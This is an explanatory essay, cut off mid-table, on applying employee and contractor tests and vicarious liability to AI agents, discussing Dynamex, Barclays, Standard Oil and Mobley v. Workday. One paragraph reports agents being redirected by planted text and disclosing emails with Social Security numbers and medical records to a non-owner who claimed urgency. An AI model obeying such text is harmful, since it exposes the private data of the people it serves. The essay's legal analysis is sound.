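# Using the Legal Tests for Employees and Contractors to Direct AI Agents and Decide Who Answers for Their Harms

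## What turns on whether a worker is an employee or a contractor

Courts in the United States and other common-law countries mainly classify people who work for others as employees or independent contractors. An employee works in someone else's business, while an independent contractor runs their own business and has the hirer, meaning the person or company the work is for, as a customer. According to the California Supreme Court's *Dynamex Operations West, Inc. v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2018), a dispute between a courier company and its drivers, the hirer of an employee must pay Social Security and payroll taxes, pay into unemployment insurance, provide workers' compensation insurance, and follow the rules on wages, hours and working conditions. The hirer of a contractor has none of these obligations, and the public may end up bearing some of the costs. The hirer is also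 generally liable when an employee carelessly injures a stranger, but not when a contractor does.

Judges and legislators have devised three main tests for distinguishing employees from contractors. The same tests might help with AI agents, meaning software that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and using tools. A business can give an AI agent work that a clerk or an outside firm used to do, and the agent can harm others by doing it badly. Whether rules about human workers are useful for AI agents depends a lot on why judges made them.

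### Paying for someone else's wrong

Ordinarily, a person has to compensate an injured stranger only for their own fault. A shop owner who hires a delivery driver without checking for a license, for example, may be at fault for the hiring. Under vicarious liability, the hirer has to pay because of its relationship with the wrongdoer, even if the hirer did nothing wrong. When the hirer is an employer, American lawyers also call this respondeat superior, which Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability*, a text for law students, translates as "let the master answer". The injured person has to prove that the worker was liable for negligence in the full legal sense, that the worker was an employee, and that the careless act fell within the scope of employment. That scope covers acts connected closely enough with the job for the employer to be liable for them.

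The same text illustrates the distinction with two people working in a store. The owner sets the clerk's hours and pay and tells the clerk how to do the job. The electrician who comes to fix the lights sets their own hours and fees, brings their own tools and decides how to do the job. Suppose one of them leaves a ladder across an aisle and a customer falls over it. The owner pays if the clerk left it there, but if the electrician did, the customer generally has to seek compensation from the electrician, unless the owner was careless too, because a hirer owes some duties of its own whatever the worker's status.

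According to *From Fidelity to Precarity* (Westbrook, 2024), the English Chief Justice Holt extended vicarious liability to injuries in a series of decisions in the 1690s. Before then, an employer was usually liable only if he had specifically authorized the wrong. Many of the early U.S. cases involved railroads. In 1853 the U.S. Supreme Court held a railroad responsible for an engineer who had driven on the wrong track. Over the next thirty years, judges held railroads responsible for other wrongs by their staff, hoping to make the companies more vigilant. The contractor rule goes back at least to *Quarman v Burnett*, an English decision of 1840.

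The contractor rule can leave people who allege serious harm with no one to claim against, as it did in the UK Supreme Court's *Barclays Bank plc (Appellant) v Various Claimants (Respondents)* (2020). From 1968 until about 1984, a doctor in Newcastle examined applicants for jobs at the bank, many of them teenage girls, alone in a room in his house. Some 126 people alleged that he had sexually assaulted them. He died in 2009 and nothing was left of his estate, so they sued the bank. The bank had made the appointments, told the applicants where to go and supplied the form for him to fill in. Two lower courts held it liable. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed because the doctor was in business on his own account. He took a fee for each report, could refuse any examination, and had a whole practice of other patients and clients. The bank chose the questions it wanted answered, but it did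 the same with its auditors. English courts do extend vicarious liability to relationships "akin to employment", such as a priest's with his bishop, but they have not extended it to true contractors.

### The reasons behind the two rules

The UK Supreme Court repeats five reasons that Lord Phillips gave in 2012 for making a hirer pay even when it is not at fault. The employer is more likely than the employee to have money and insurance. The employee was acting on the employer's behalf. The activity was probably part of the employer's business. The employer created the risk by giving the employee that work. The employee was, more or less, under the employer's control.

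Lord Reed pointed out in a 2016 case, about a prisoner who injured the manager of a prison kitchen, that these reasons are not equally important. Having money is not a principled reason to make someone pay, though the lack of any other source of compensation may sometimes count. Control matters less than it once did, because a modern employer can often tell a skilled employee what to do but not how to do it, though a total absence of control still counts against liability. The remaining reason is that whoever puts another person to work in their own business, for their own benefit, has created a risk and should bear it. The Supreme Court of Canada reasoned similarly in *Bazley v Curry* (1999), and added that liability gives victims an adequate remedy and deters employers from running the risk. Writers on the subject also argue that liability spreads losses, since a business can insure and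 include the premium in its prices, so that many customers each bear a little of a loss that could ruin one victim.

Most of this is reversed for a contractor. Singapore's highest court reasoned in 2017 that a contractor by definition runs a separate enterprise, so it is unfair to hold the customer liable for the contractor's wrongs. In *Borello* (1989), a workers' compensation case about cucumber pickers, the California court reasoned more practically that the provider of a service should bear the risk of injuries at work when the provider has primary control over safety, is best placed to spread the cost as a business expense, and has freely chosen the burdens along with the benefits of self-employment. The cucumber pickers met none of those conditions, and the court held that they were employees.

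Not everyone finds the reasons convincing. Oliver Wendell Holmes complained in 1881 that vicarious liability ran against the "instinct of justice". Neyers, in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability*, argues that none of the proposed reasons, including control, compensation, deterrence and loss-spreading, accounts for the rules courts actually apply. That seems right for at least some of them. If the ability to pay were the reason, it would be hard to see why Barclays should not have paid. Lord Hobhouse warned in 2001 that explaining why a rule exists is different from defining when it applies, and the court in the Barclays case relied on that warning when it refused to turn Lord Phillips's five reasons into a test.

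The contractor rule also gives companies an incentive to give risky work to outside parties. Van Loo (2020), in *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability*, argues that the usual account, in which firms escape liability by outsourcing to contractors or setting up subsidiaries, is out of date. On his reading, the most important factors are whether a company can monitor the outside party and whether it can punish that party, and surveillance software and market concentration have made both much easier. Part of this is a proposal about how courts should reason. Van Loo calls the present doctrine muddled, with more than ten factors that can hide these two.

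### Three tests for different purposes

Under the control test, a court asks whether the hirer has the right to control the manner and means of the work, and not only its result. The right counts even if the hirer never uses it. Judges developed the test in injury cases, where it made sense because the more say a hirer has over how a cart is driven, the stronger the case for making the hirer pay for a collision. According to the California Supreme Court, judges in that state then applied the test to twentieth-century social legislation, such as unemployment insurance, and considered a list of secondary facts alongside control. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1992 that the test is also the default for federal statutes that use the word "employee" without a helpful definition.

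The economic reality test came out of the labor statutes of the 1930s. A court applying it asks whether the worker depends economically on the hirer or is really in business for themselves. The test is used mainly under the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal law on minimum wages and overtime, which defines "employ" to include "suffer or permit to work". Legislators took that phrase from child labor laws, where it made factory owners responsible for work arrangements they could otherwise have disowned. One manufacturer had to answer for injuries to a boy whose father had brought him in to oil the machines. The economic reality test covers more workers than the control test because its purpose is to protect people who have little bargaining power and need the income. Its details change with the administration. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under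 the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026), a final rule announced on November 19, replaces regulations from 2024 with a shorter analysis close to that of 2021, and takes effect on January 22, 2027.

The ABC test presumes that every worker is an employee unless the hirer proves all three of its conditions: the worker is free from the hirer's control, does work outside the hirer's usual business, and has an independent trade. Most states that use the test do so to decide who can claim unemployment insurance; a background paper from the California State Assembly counts more than 30 of them. New Jersey's highest court adopted it for wage claims in 2015, and California's did the same in *Dynamex* in 2018. The test was attractive because it is more predictable than having a judge weigh every circumstance. Under that approach, neither side knows whether the worker is an employee until the lawsuit is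 over, and a company can write its contracts with the list of factors in mind.

The same worker can be an employee under one legal test and a contractor under another. This problem arose within a single lawsuit in *Dynamex*. The drivers claimed overtime under California's wage orders, the state's regulations on pay and hours. They also claimed business expenses such as fuel and tolls, some of which fell under a different part of the Labor Code. The intermediate appeal court applied the broad wage-order definition to the wage claims and the older multi-factor test from *Borello* to the expenses outside the wage orders. A driver could in principle be an employee when claiming overtime and a contractor when claiming tolls. The company objected that using two tests would produce inconsistent results. The California Supreme Court, which was deciding only the wage-order question, accepted that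 it might, because statutes with different purposes can cover different people.

English judges have reached a similar position, though until recently they largely assumed that a person was an employee for every purpose or for none. In the Barclays case, Lady Hale declined to tie vicarious liability to the category of "worker" in employment legislation, which covers some self-employed people. She said this would be "going too far down the road to tidiness", because the two concepts had developed for different reasons. The new federal rule is limited in a similar way. It covers only the Fair Labor Standards Act and two other statutes that use the Act's definition, and the U.S. Department of Labor states that it does not change tax law, other federal laws or state law.

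So a ruling that a courier is an employee for minimum-wage purposes does not by itself oblige the courier company to pay a cyclist he knocks down. Of the three tests, only the control test began as a way to decide whether a company must pay for harm its worker causes to others.

### Direction, payment and mutual duties

People often speak of "employee status" as one thing, but it bundles together three matters that can come apart.

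A worker's status affects who may direct the work. A store owner can tell a clerk which customer to serve next, but an owner who hires an electrician to provide working lights has no general right to dictate the order of the wiring. Under the control test, the right to direct the work is also the main evidence of employment, so a hirer who insists on directing every step tends to become an employer and liable for the worker's mistakes. Leaving the details to the worker helps a hirer avoid this only up to a point. In *Borello*, the grower did not supervise the picking, but the court still found that the pickers were employees because the grower ran the whole operation around the picking, which could be done in only one way.

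Whether a worker is an employee or a contractor also affects who compensates third parties the worker harms, through the rules of vicarious liability. Finally, it affects what the hirer and the worker owe each other. An employer mainly owes the wages, insurance and working conditions already mentioned. The worker's duties include loyalty, at least where the worker is a legal agent, meaning a person or company that acts on another's behalf and under that other's control. Westbrook describes loyalty as the most notable duty legal agents owe, and notes that a legal agent can also commit the hirer to contracts. Employees are often legal agents, but so are some contractors, such as lawyers.

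### Where an AI agent does not fit

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) compares AI agents to an autopilot and the language models underneath them to a copilot. A language model produces text on request, while an AI agent takes a goal, makes a plan and carries it out with tools such as search engines, spreadsheets and a web browser. OpenAI's Operator, an early agent released in January 2025, could order groceries and book flights by clicking and typing in a browser. By late 2026, such tasks are routine, and AI agents handle much longer jobs with nobody watching.

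Kolt takes an example from a 2023 magazine article by the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, in which a user gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Suppose the user then leaves the agent to pick products, order stock, write descriptions, set prices and answer complaints on its own. It wrongly describes a heater as safe for a child's bedroom, and a buyer's house burns down. If a hired shop manager had written that description, the buyer's lawyer would know to show that the manager was negligent and then ask whether the manager was an employee.

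With an AI agent, the lawyer cannot take even the first step, because the agent is not a legal person. Nobody can sue it, and since it cannot be liable for negligence, it strictly speaking has no liability for a hirer to answer for. It also owns nothing, so it could not pay a judgment. It earns no wage and has no living to make, so the economic reality test lacks its usual subject, and it has no trade of its own to satisfy the last part of the ABC test. Despite the name, it is not a legal agent either. The American Law Institute's standard summary of agency law, which Kolt quotes, defines agency as a relationship in which one "person" agrees to act for another and under that other's control. Scholars have argued since at least 1992 over whether software could become a legal person. If it could, the analysis would change a great deal, but for now the tests have to be applied under current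 law.

The reasons for vicarious liability fit the example much better than its formal requirements do. The user wanted the profit, started the business, created the risk by handing over the money, and could have demanded to approve every product description. The example has nearly everything on Lord Phillips's list except a human employee. The reasons for not holding a contractor's customer liable assume that the contractor is someone else with a business, an income and perhaps an insurance policy. Treating the AI agent itself as the contractor would leave the buyer of the heater, like the Barclays claimants, with nobody to pay compensation for the wrong. Lord Hobhouse's warning still applies, though, because good reasons for making the user pay are not a rule under which a court can order it.

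However, companies stand behind the software. A lab trained the model. A vendor may have built the model into an AI agent and sold access to it. The deployer, here the user with the $100,000, put the agent to work. All of them can own property, buy insurance and appear in court, and a vendor that sells to thousands of customers looks much like an independent contractor. Which of them answers for harm the agent does? And before any harm is done, how much autonomy should the deployer give the agent, meaning how many steps should it take without a person's approval?

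## Identifying the hirer, the supplier and the worker when an AI agent acts

All three tests compare a worker with a hirer, so a court must identify both before applying any of them. This is easy with a courier, but with an AI agent there is more than one plausible answer, and the answer affects whom an injured person can sue.

Suppose an online retailer uses an AI agent to handle refund requests and check them for fraud. A vendor built the agent on a lab's model and sells access to the agent. The retailer, which is the deployer, writes the agent's instructions, caps each refund at $500 and can switch the agent off at any time. Within those limits, the agent decides which records to open, what to ask the customer, whether to pay, and whether to report suspected fraud to the payment network in the retailer's name. It handles 10,000 cases a month, and the retailer pays the vendor a fee for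 each. One day the agent wrongly reports an honest customer as a fraudster, which costs her $40,000. The refund cap limits only the retailer's losses, so it doesn't protect her.

Nobody at the retailer, the vendor or the lab saw the report before it went out. Suppose also that a human clerk would have been legally at fault for sending the same report on the same evidence. Who is the worker?

### The software as the worker

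On one reading, the AI agent is the worker and the retailer is its employer. The agent handles the retailer's cases under the retailer's instructions, as a clerk used to, and the retailer can switch it off much as it could dismiss a clerk. The customer would sue the retailer and would not have to show that anyone there was careless. The vendor and the lab would matter little to the claim, as would a college that had trained a human clerk.

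Under present law, an AI agent can be a worker only by analogy. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of agency law, takes the view in a comment that a computer program cannot be a legal agent and is an instrument of the person who uses it. If the program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the consequences for the user are the same as with any other faulty instrument. The Restatement is not a statute and a court could depart from it, but American judges rely on it heavily.

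Treating the agent as an instrument also points to the retailer, since the retailer was using it, but the customer generally has to show that the retailer itself was careless, for example by switching on fraud reports without testing them first. If the retailer picked a reputable vendor, tested the agent and checked a sample of its cases, she may well lose. An employer who had taken the same care with a clerk would still have to pay for the clerk's mistake. The employer analogy therefore matters most when the deployer was careful and the agent caused harm anyway.

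In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), Anat Lior compared the things to which lawyers have likened AI, including products, animals and "electronic persons", and concluded that the relationship between a hirer and a legal agent fits best. On that view, the employer's liability also carries over, so the person in the hirer's position pays for the harm without proof of fault. Victims then have someone to claim against without software first having to become a legal person.

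An employer is liable only if the worker did something wrong, however, so a court applying the analogy would need some equivalent of negligence for software. It could ask whether a careful clerk with the same records would have sent the report, or whether a good AI agent would have. Without such a standard, the retailer would have to pay even a customer whose records really did look like fraud, which an employer of a human clerk would not have to do.

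Kolt makes a more limited use of agency law, combining it with the economic theory of delegation to describe what can go wrong when someone hands over a task: the hirer has less information than the worker, the worker has discretion, and the worker may not be loyal. Hirers usually respond with incentives, monitoring and penalties. Kolt doubts that these will work well on software that makes decisions that people cannot interpret, and makes them very quickly and in very large numbers. The refund agent has no bonus to lose, and a supervisor reading every case would have four minutes for each, even working around the clock. This analysis does not depend on the software being a legal agent, and it does not settle whom the customer should sue.

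### The vendor as the worker

On the other reading, the retailer has outsourced its refund desk to the vendor, which uses software instead of call center staff and charges for each case. The vendor is a legal person and the AI agent is just its equipment, so the difficulties about the legal status of software do not arise.

The customer would now first try to show that the vendor was careless in building or running the agent. Whether she could also make the retailer pay would depend on the vendor's status, and the vendor looks like an independent contractor.

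However, some contractors are also legal agents, so the retailer could still be answerable. The Restatement distinguishes employees from other legal agents by the hirer's right to control the manner and means of their work (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). A federal appeals court held in 2020 that a "minimal level of control" is enough for a legal agent, while employment requires a "much more significant and intrusive" right of control. The vendor could easily meet the first standard and fail the second.

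That would help the customer because a message caused her loss. Under the Restatement, a hirer can be liable when a legal agent commits a wrong through a communication that it appears to have the hirer's authority to make, even if the agent is not an employee. The fraud report went out in the retailer's name, and the payment network had no reason to doubt that the retailer had authorized it. If the vendor's software had instead steered a delivery robot into the customer's leg, this rule would not apply. To hold the retailer liable, she would then have to show that the vendor was an employee or that the retailer was itself at fault.

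The vendor reading applies only when a vendor supplies the agent. A retailer with good engineers could instead download a model whose weights a lab has published and build the refund agent itself. Chang argues that no agency relationship then arises between the lab and the business, because the business has delegated nothing to the lab, and that the business is liable. The software and its mistake could be the same in both cases, but the customer of the retailer that built its own agent has one fewer company to sue and must again argue about whether software is more like an employee or a tool.

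### Control by several companies at once

Both readings assume one hirer and one worker. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue that the comparison with human agents fails on this point. A lab sets the model's weights, another company may host the model, a developer adds the instructions and tools that turn it into an agent, and the user types a request. Each shapes what the agent does, but the user cannot see or change most of this setup and has no contract with most of the companies. The paper argues that it is unclear who the hirer is and that no single company fills the role of legal agent. It also concludes that respondeat superior does not fit AI agents.

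Outsiders can also interfere with an AI agent. It handles the text it reads in much the same way as its instructions, so a stranger can sometimes redirect it by leaving a sentence in a file. People can bribe or deceive a human clerk, but not in that way. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Shapira and others in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails, containing Social Security numbers, bank details and medical records, after someone who was not their owner called the request urgent. In the refund example, a real fraudster might word a complaint so that the agent reports somebody else.

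This is a good objection to treating the software as the worker, but it is less damaging to the vendor reading. Human arrangements often involve several layers of companies, and, as Cheong and colleagues acknowledge, the law handles these by treating each link as a separate two-party relationship. Here, the retailer hires the vendor, and the vendor buys from the lab. The retailer also has more say than the person in their typical example, who asks an assistant to book a flight home, because the retailer signed a contract with the vendor and wrote the instructions.

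Under the borrowed-employee rule, when one firm lends a worker to another, the borrower answers for the worker's wrongs if control over the work has passed to it. Otherwise the lender does. In *Standard Oil Co. v. Anderson* (1909), a stevedore was loading a ship with cases of oil, and Standard Oil supplied a winch and a man to operate it for $1.50 per thousand cases. The winchman lowered a load too soon and injured one of the stevedore's men. Standard Oil argued that the winchman was working for the stevedore, whose crew signaled him when to hoist and lower. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he was still working for Standard Oil, because the signals were the ordinary cooperation that two crews need on one job, and Standard Oil had hired him, paid him and kept the sole right to fire him.

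If the AI agent is the winchman, the vendor is in Standard Oil's position and the retailer is in the stevedore's. The vendor even charges by the case, as Standard Oil did. The retailer can stop using the agent, much as a business can send a temporary worker back to the agency, but only the vendor can rebuild the agent or withdraw it from everyone. The rule therefore favors holding the vendor responsible.

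The retailer's instructions could change that, because they can go well beyond a hoisting signal. If the retailer told the agent to report anyone who asks for three refunds in a month, and the agent did, the retailer directed the act that hurt the customer. If the retailer told it only to report fraud, and the agent misread a delivery record, there is a stronger case that the vendor was in control. Under an earlier Restatement, from 1958, a worker can likewise be the borrower's employee for some acts and not for others.

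A clause in the vendor's contract would probably not settle which company is liable to an injured person. In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbor board hired out a crane and its driver on terms that made the driver the servant of the firm hiring the crane. The House of Lords still held the board liable to the man the driver injured, because the firm could tell the driver what to lift but not how to work the crane. Terms like these can decide which company finally bears the loss, but the injured person never agreed to them.

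The borrowed-employee rule works badly when applied a second time, with the lab as lender and the vendor as borrower. The lab can change or withdraw its model, which is something like a power to dismiss. But the rule depends on control over the work as it happens, and most of the lab's influence comes from training finished before the retailer's case existed. The lab therefore seems closer to the manufacturer of the winch than to an employer lending out a worker.

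The traditional rule also tends to pick one employer, even though both the retailer and the vendor in the refund example could have blocked fraud reports. English law is more flexible. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), a fitter's mate working under supervisors from two firms crawled through some ducting, broke a sprinkler and flooded a factory. The Court of Appeal held both firms liable because either supervisor could have stopped him. That seems the better model for an AI agent that follows a retailer's instructions on a vendor's system. But the rule depends on a human employee having done something wrong, so a court would have to accept the employer analogy before applying it to an agent.

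### Mobley v. Workday and the delegated function

American courts have taken the vendor reading furthest in a discrimination case about hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that screen applicants through Workday, a supplier of human resources software. All of them rejected him. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. Another job closely matched contract work he was already doing for the same company. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

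Federal laws against employment discrimination apply to an "employer", which they define to include "any agent of" an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Mobley argued that Workday was the legal agent of the companies that had rejected him for jobs. Workday answered that it was a software vendor and that the laws did not cover it. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the case go ahead on Mobley's theory.

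Lin looked at what the employers had delegated. If an employer hands a third party a function that employers traditionally perform, such as hiring or firing, the third party can be liable as the employer's agent. She relied on appeals court decisions that did not involve AI. In one from 1982, an outside administrator calculated pensions from mortality tables that gave men higher payments than women. The court focused on the employer's delegation of its responsibility for benefits and ignored how the administrator calculated them. Lin therefore thought it made no difference whether Workday rejected applicants using software or a person reading résumés.

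She also explained that a software maker is not an employer's agent if its product takes no part in choosing whom to hire. For example, an employer might sort applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and reject everyone over forty, or send its rejections by email. Neither use would make the maker of the spreadsheet or email program its agent. According to the complaint, Workday's software did take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, and did not just apply the employers' own criteria "in a rote way".

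Workday had cited an earlier appeals decision that supervisors are not personally liable under these laws, partly because employers control them so closely that making the employer pay is enough to correct the supervisors' conduct. Lin replied that nobody had alleged such tight control over Workday. The customers' lack of control therefore counted in favor of holding Workday liable, whereas under the control test it would count against calling Workday an employee. The two positions are consistent because Lin was deciding whether the supplier is liable for its own part in the work, while the control test helps decide whether the hirer must pay for the supplier's wrongs.

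Lin used a hypothetical to show why the supplier's own liability matters. A vendor sells employers a screening tool that it knows will reject every graduate of historically Black colleges, but the employers don't know this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin pointed out that if vendors were exempt too, it seemed nobody would be liable for it.

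### What the court has decided so far

A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the facts in the complaint are true. Lin therefore held that Workday would count as an agent if Mobley proved what he alleged. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. She also rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, because he had found the jobs himself and Workday only screened him afterwards. His claims of disparate impact remained. A practice has a disparate impact when it falls more heavily on one group, whether or not anyone intended it.

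In the same court's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged forty and over so they could join the age claim. Workday objected that it does not recommend anyone. One of its tools compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and grades the match from "strong" to "low", and employers can ignore the grade or turn the tool off. Lin answered that taking part in a decision includes more than automatically rejecting people, and that someone graded "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation. The standard at this stage is lenient, and the order only allowed notices to be sent. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

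Workday has challenged the case repeatedly in 2026. It argued that the age claim depended on a 2017 ruling that had deferred to a federal agency's reading of the law, a kind of deference the U.S. Supreme Court no longer permits. Lin answered that the 2017 ruling had not rested on deference, HR Dive reported. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* dates that order to March 6 and sums up its effect as "not much, carry on". In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the age question early, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026), so no appeals court has yet reviewed her ruling on it. In other cases, federal appeals courts have held that job applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination law.

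The order of June 22 matters more for the roles of hirer and supplier. Workday argued that, under California's discrimination law, its liability as an agent had to depend on its customers' liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin rejected this argument, relying on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that makes an agent directly liable for its own part in activities the law regulates. Under that approach, a victim can sue the supplier without first showing that the hirer did anything wrong.

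Workday made its fullest reply on November 10, when it opposed the plaintiffs' request to sue on behalf of classes of applicants and asked Lin to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday's description of itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenged". Workday says that each customer switches on and configures the tools, that recruiters decide whom to reject, and that a court could therefore judge agency only one job at a time. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened the great majority of the people who joined. It adds that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet found that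 the software discriminated against anyone, or that Workday was in fact any employer's agent.

### How much of the decision the vendor makes

Workday's point about recruiters is serious, because a tool that only advises looks more like the spreadsheet. Chang proposes a test of "decisional weight", meaning how much of the decision the employer has actually handed over. Under this test, a vendor is an agent if its software rejects applicants before any human sees them, but not if it only supplies a database with no scoring. Where the software recommends and a recruiter decides, the vendor's status depends on what recruiters do in practice. Chang would still treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters could overrule the software but almost never do.

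This also lets Chang answer the objection that employers cannot control software whose workings they cannot inspect. Employers can still cancel the contract, turn features off, audit the results and overrule individual decisions, and a right to control exists even if nobody uses it. But nearly every business customer can cancel a contract and reject bad work. If that were enough, almost all contractors would be legal agents, so Chang's theory has to rest mainly on decisional weight. Chang finds support in California regulations of October 2025, which define an agent as anyone who exercises a function traditionally exercised by the employer, including through an automated system. Chang counts the regulators, Judge Lin and the plaintiffs' lawyers as three independent drafters who reached the same view. This overstates their independence, since the regulators finished their text after Lin's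 first ruling and the lawyers were arguing for their clients.

The delegated-function test applies easily to the refund agent, although Workday's disputed tools do a simpler job, grading and ranking applicants. Retailers have always decided for themselves which refunds to pay and which customers to report. This retailer has handed both decisions to the vendor's system, and no person reviews the report before it goes out. Under Lin's reasoning, the vendor would be the retailer's legal agent. Having an employee click "approve" on each report would not change that under Chang's test if the employee did so 10,000 times a month.

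The customer would gain less from this than Mobley did. Mobley could sue Workday as an agent because Congress wrote "any agent" into the discrimination laws, but ordinary negligence law has no such provision. The customer would still have to prove that the vendor was careless. To hold the retailer liable for that carelessness, she could rely on the vendor's apparent authority to send the report, or try to show that the retailer controlled the vendor's work enough to count as its employer.

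## Applying the control test to an AI agent

Judges developed the control test for injury claims, so it is the natural starting point for the customer whom the refund agent wrongly reported. The test gives a fairly clear answer if the vendor is the worker. If the AI agent is the worker, the answer depends on whether a hirer's ability to redirect or stop the work at any moment counts as control when no person chooses the steps.

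### The wording of the test

American courts still take most of the test from an older summary of agency law. Under the *Restatement of the Law (Second) Agency* (1958), an employee, or "servant" in the language of the time, is a worker whose "physical conduct" on the job the hirer controls or has the right to control. The hirer of an independent contractor has no such control. Section 220 lists ten matters for a court to weigh:

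1. how much control the agreement gives the hirer over the details of the work
2. whether the worker has a distinct occupation or business
3. whether people in that line of work usually have a supervisor or work as unsupervised specialists
4. how much skill the work takes
5. who supplies the tools and the place of work
6. how long the job lasts
7. whether the hirer pays by the time or by the job
8. whether the work is part of the hirer's regular business
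9. whether the two sides believe they are employer and employee
10. whether the hirer is in business at all

Courts can add to the list. In California, for example, a right to dismiss the worker at will is strong evidence of employment.

Under the newer definition, in § 7.07 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an employee is a legal agent whose hirer "controls or has the right to control the manner and means" of the work. This suits software better, since the refund agent has no physical conduct to control. But it requires every employee to be a legal agent, which software cannot be, however tightly the retailer controls it. Oregon judges explained in *Viado v. Domino's Pizza, LLC* (2009) that even detailed control over someone's actions does not create an agency relationship unless that person also agrees to act on the hirer's behalf.

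Courts don't just count how many of the ten matters favor each side, as the Delaware Supreme Court's *Falconi v. Coombs & Coombs, Inc* (2006) illustrates. Michael Falconi, a restaurant cook, went to work as a mechanic in a garage and later claimed workers' compensation for an injury. A state board decided he was a contractor. The owners recorded his pay in a notebook under "Subcontractor", he used his own tools, and he usually didn't need anyone to tell him how to fix a car.

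The Delaware Supreme Court accepted all the board's factual findings and still held that Falconi, a mechanic, was an employee. He worked at the garage from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. for $80 a day, wore its uniform and repaired cars in the order the owner chose. He used his own tools, but this counted for little because mechanics usually do, and the garage supplied the heavy equipment. The owner believed that Falconi was a contractor, but under an official comment on § 220 of the Restatement (Second) of Agency, such beliefs matter only as evidence that one side took control and the other submitted to it.

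### Means, results and unused rights

If a hirer controls only the result of the work, the worker is a contractor, so much depends on how a court defines the result. In *Alexander v. FedEx Ground Package System Inc* (2014), about 2,300 California drivers claimed wages and expenses as employees. FedEx required them to be clean shaven, paint their vans a particular shade of white and install shelves of set dimensions. It argued that it controlled only results. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed that the result was timely and professional delivery, but held that no reasonable jury could treat detailed rules about grooming and shelves as part of it.

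By the same reasoning, the result the retailer wants is correct refund decisions and polite handling of customers. The $500 cap resembles a budget, which a client can give any contractor. But the retailer dictates how the AI agent does the work when it tells the agent to check the delivery record before paying a refund, or to report anyone who asks for three refunds in a month.

The hirer also doesn't have to use its control. FedEx drivers needed the company's consent to take on a second route, and could hire only helpers who met its standards. The Ninth Circuit considered it irrelevant whether FedEx had ever refused. For the same reason, a shop owner who has trusted a clerk for years and never corrects her is still her employer. The control doesn't have to be complete either. FedEx did not dictate the drivers' routes or the order of their deliveries, but they were still employees.

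It is less clear how little direction a company can give and still be an employer. The Ninth Circuit discussed two earlier California cases about couriers who used their own vehicles. In the 2006 case, the company gave no directions about routes or how to deliver, but the court upheld a finding that the couriers were employees because the company kept all the control it needed over the operation as a whole. In the 1991 case, the company told a driver little more than where to go and to "be careful", and he was a contractor. Someone who gives an AI agent a goal and a few warnings is in much the same position as both companies.

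### The refund agent under the test

The table applies the § 220 list, along with the power to dismiss, to the AI agent as if it were the retailer's worker.

| Factor | In the refund example | Points to |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The retailer writes them and can change them at any time, but the AI agent chooses the steps | Employment if an unused right to control is enough; otherwise contracting |
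| Own occupation or business | The AI agent cannot have one | No meaning |
| Usual supervision | Refund clerks normally have a supervisor | Employment |
| Skill | A new clerk can learn the work quickly | Employment |
| Tools and place | The retailer's records and accounts; the vendor's system | Unclear |
| Length of the relationship | Continuous, with no set end | Employment, weakly |
| Payment | The AI agent earns nothing; the fee goes to the vendor | No meaning |
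| Regular business | Handling refunds is part of running a store | Employment |
| Beliefs | The retailer thinks it has bought software, and there is no second party to ask | No meaning |
| Hirer in business | The retailer is a business | Employment, weakly |
| Power to dismiss | The retailer can switch the AI agent off without giving a reason | Employment, weakly |

Only the AI agent's choice of its own steps points clearly to contracting in the table. This is weaker evidence for employee status than it seems, because most signs of a contractor, such as invoices and other customers, are signs of a separate business, and software cannot have a business. The Delaware judges noted that Falconi did not hold himself out as the owner of a business, which was relevant because he could have done so, but the same fact about an AI agent is not evidence either way.

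Some signs of employment are also weaker because the reasons for them don't apply to software. Under a comment on § 220, the length of the job matters because a worker on a short job is less likely to submit to control over details. But the refund agent follows instructions as readily in its first minute as after a year. Skill matters partly because a hirer who doesn't understand the work can hardly direct it. A manager at the retailer understands refunds but may not know how the model concluded that a particular customer was lying.

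The retailer's power to dismiss the AI agent is weak evidence of control, even though no notice period or employment law limits it. Dismissal matters in the human cases because a worker who fears losing the job will obey. An AI agent has no job to lose, so switching it off prevents further mistakes but does not make it careful beforehand. The power is also too common to prove much. Under § 3.10 of the newer Restatement, any hirer can withdraw a legal agent's authority at any time, whatever their contract provides, and clients regularly do this to lawyers who are not their employees.

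The result also depends on which factors a court uses. In a 2024 ruling on a traffic injury, a New York court considered whether the worker worked at his own convenience, could take other jobs, received fringe benefits, was on the payroll and had a fixed schedule. All five describe a person's working life, so a New York judge deciding a case about the refund agent would have little to apply except the general question of control.

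### The vendor under the test

The vendor can contract, earn money and have other customers, so every factor has a meaning.

| Factor | In the refund example | Points to |
|---|---|---|
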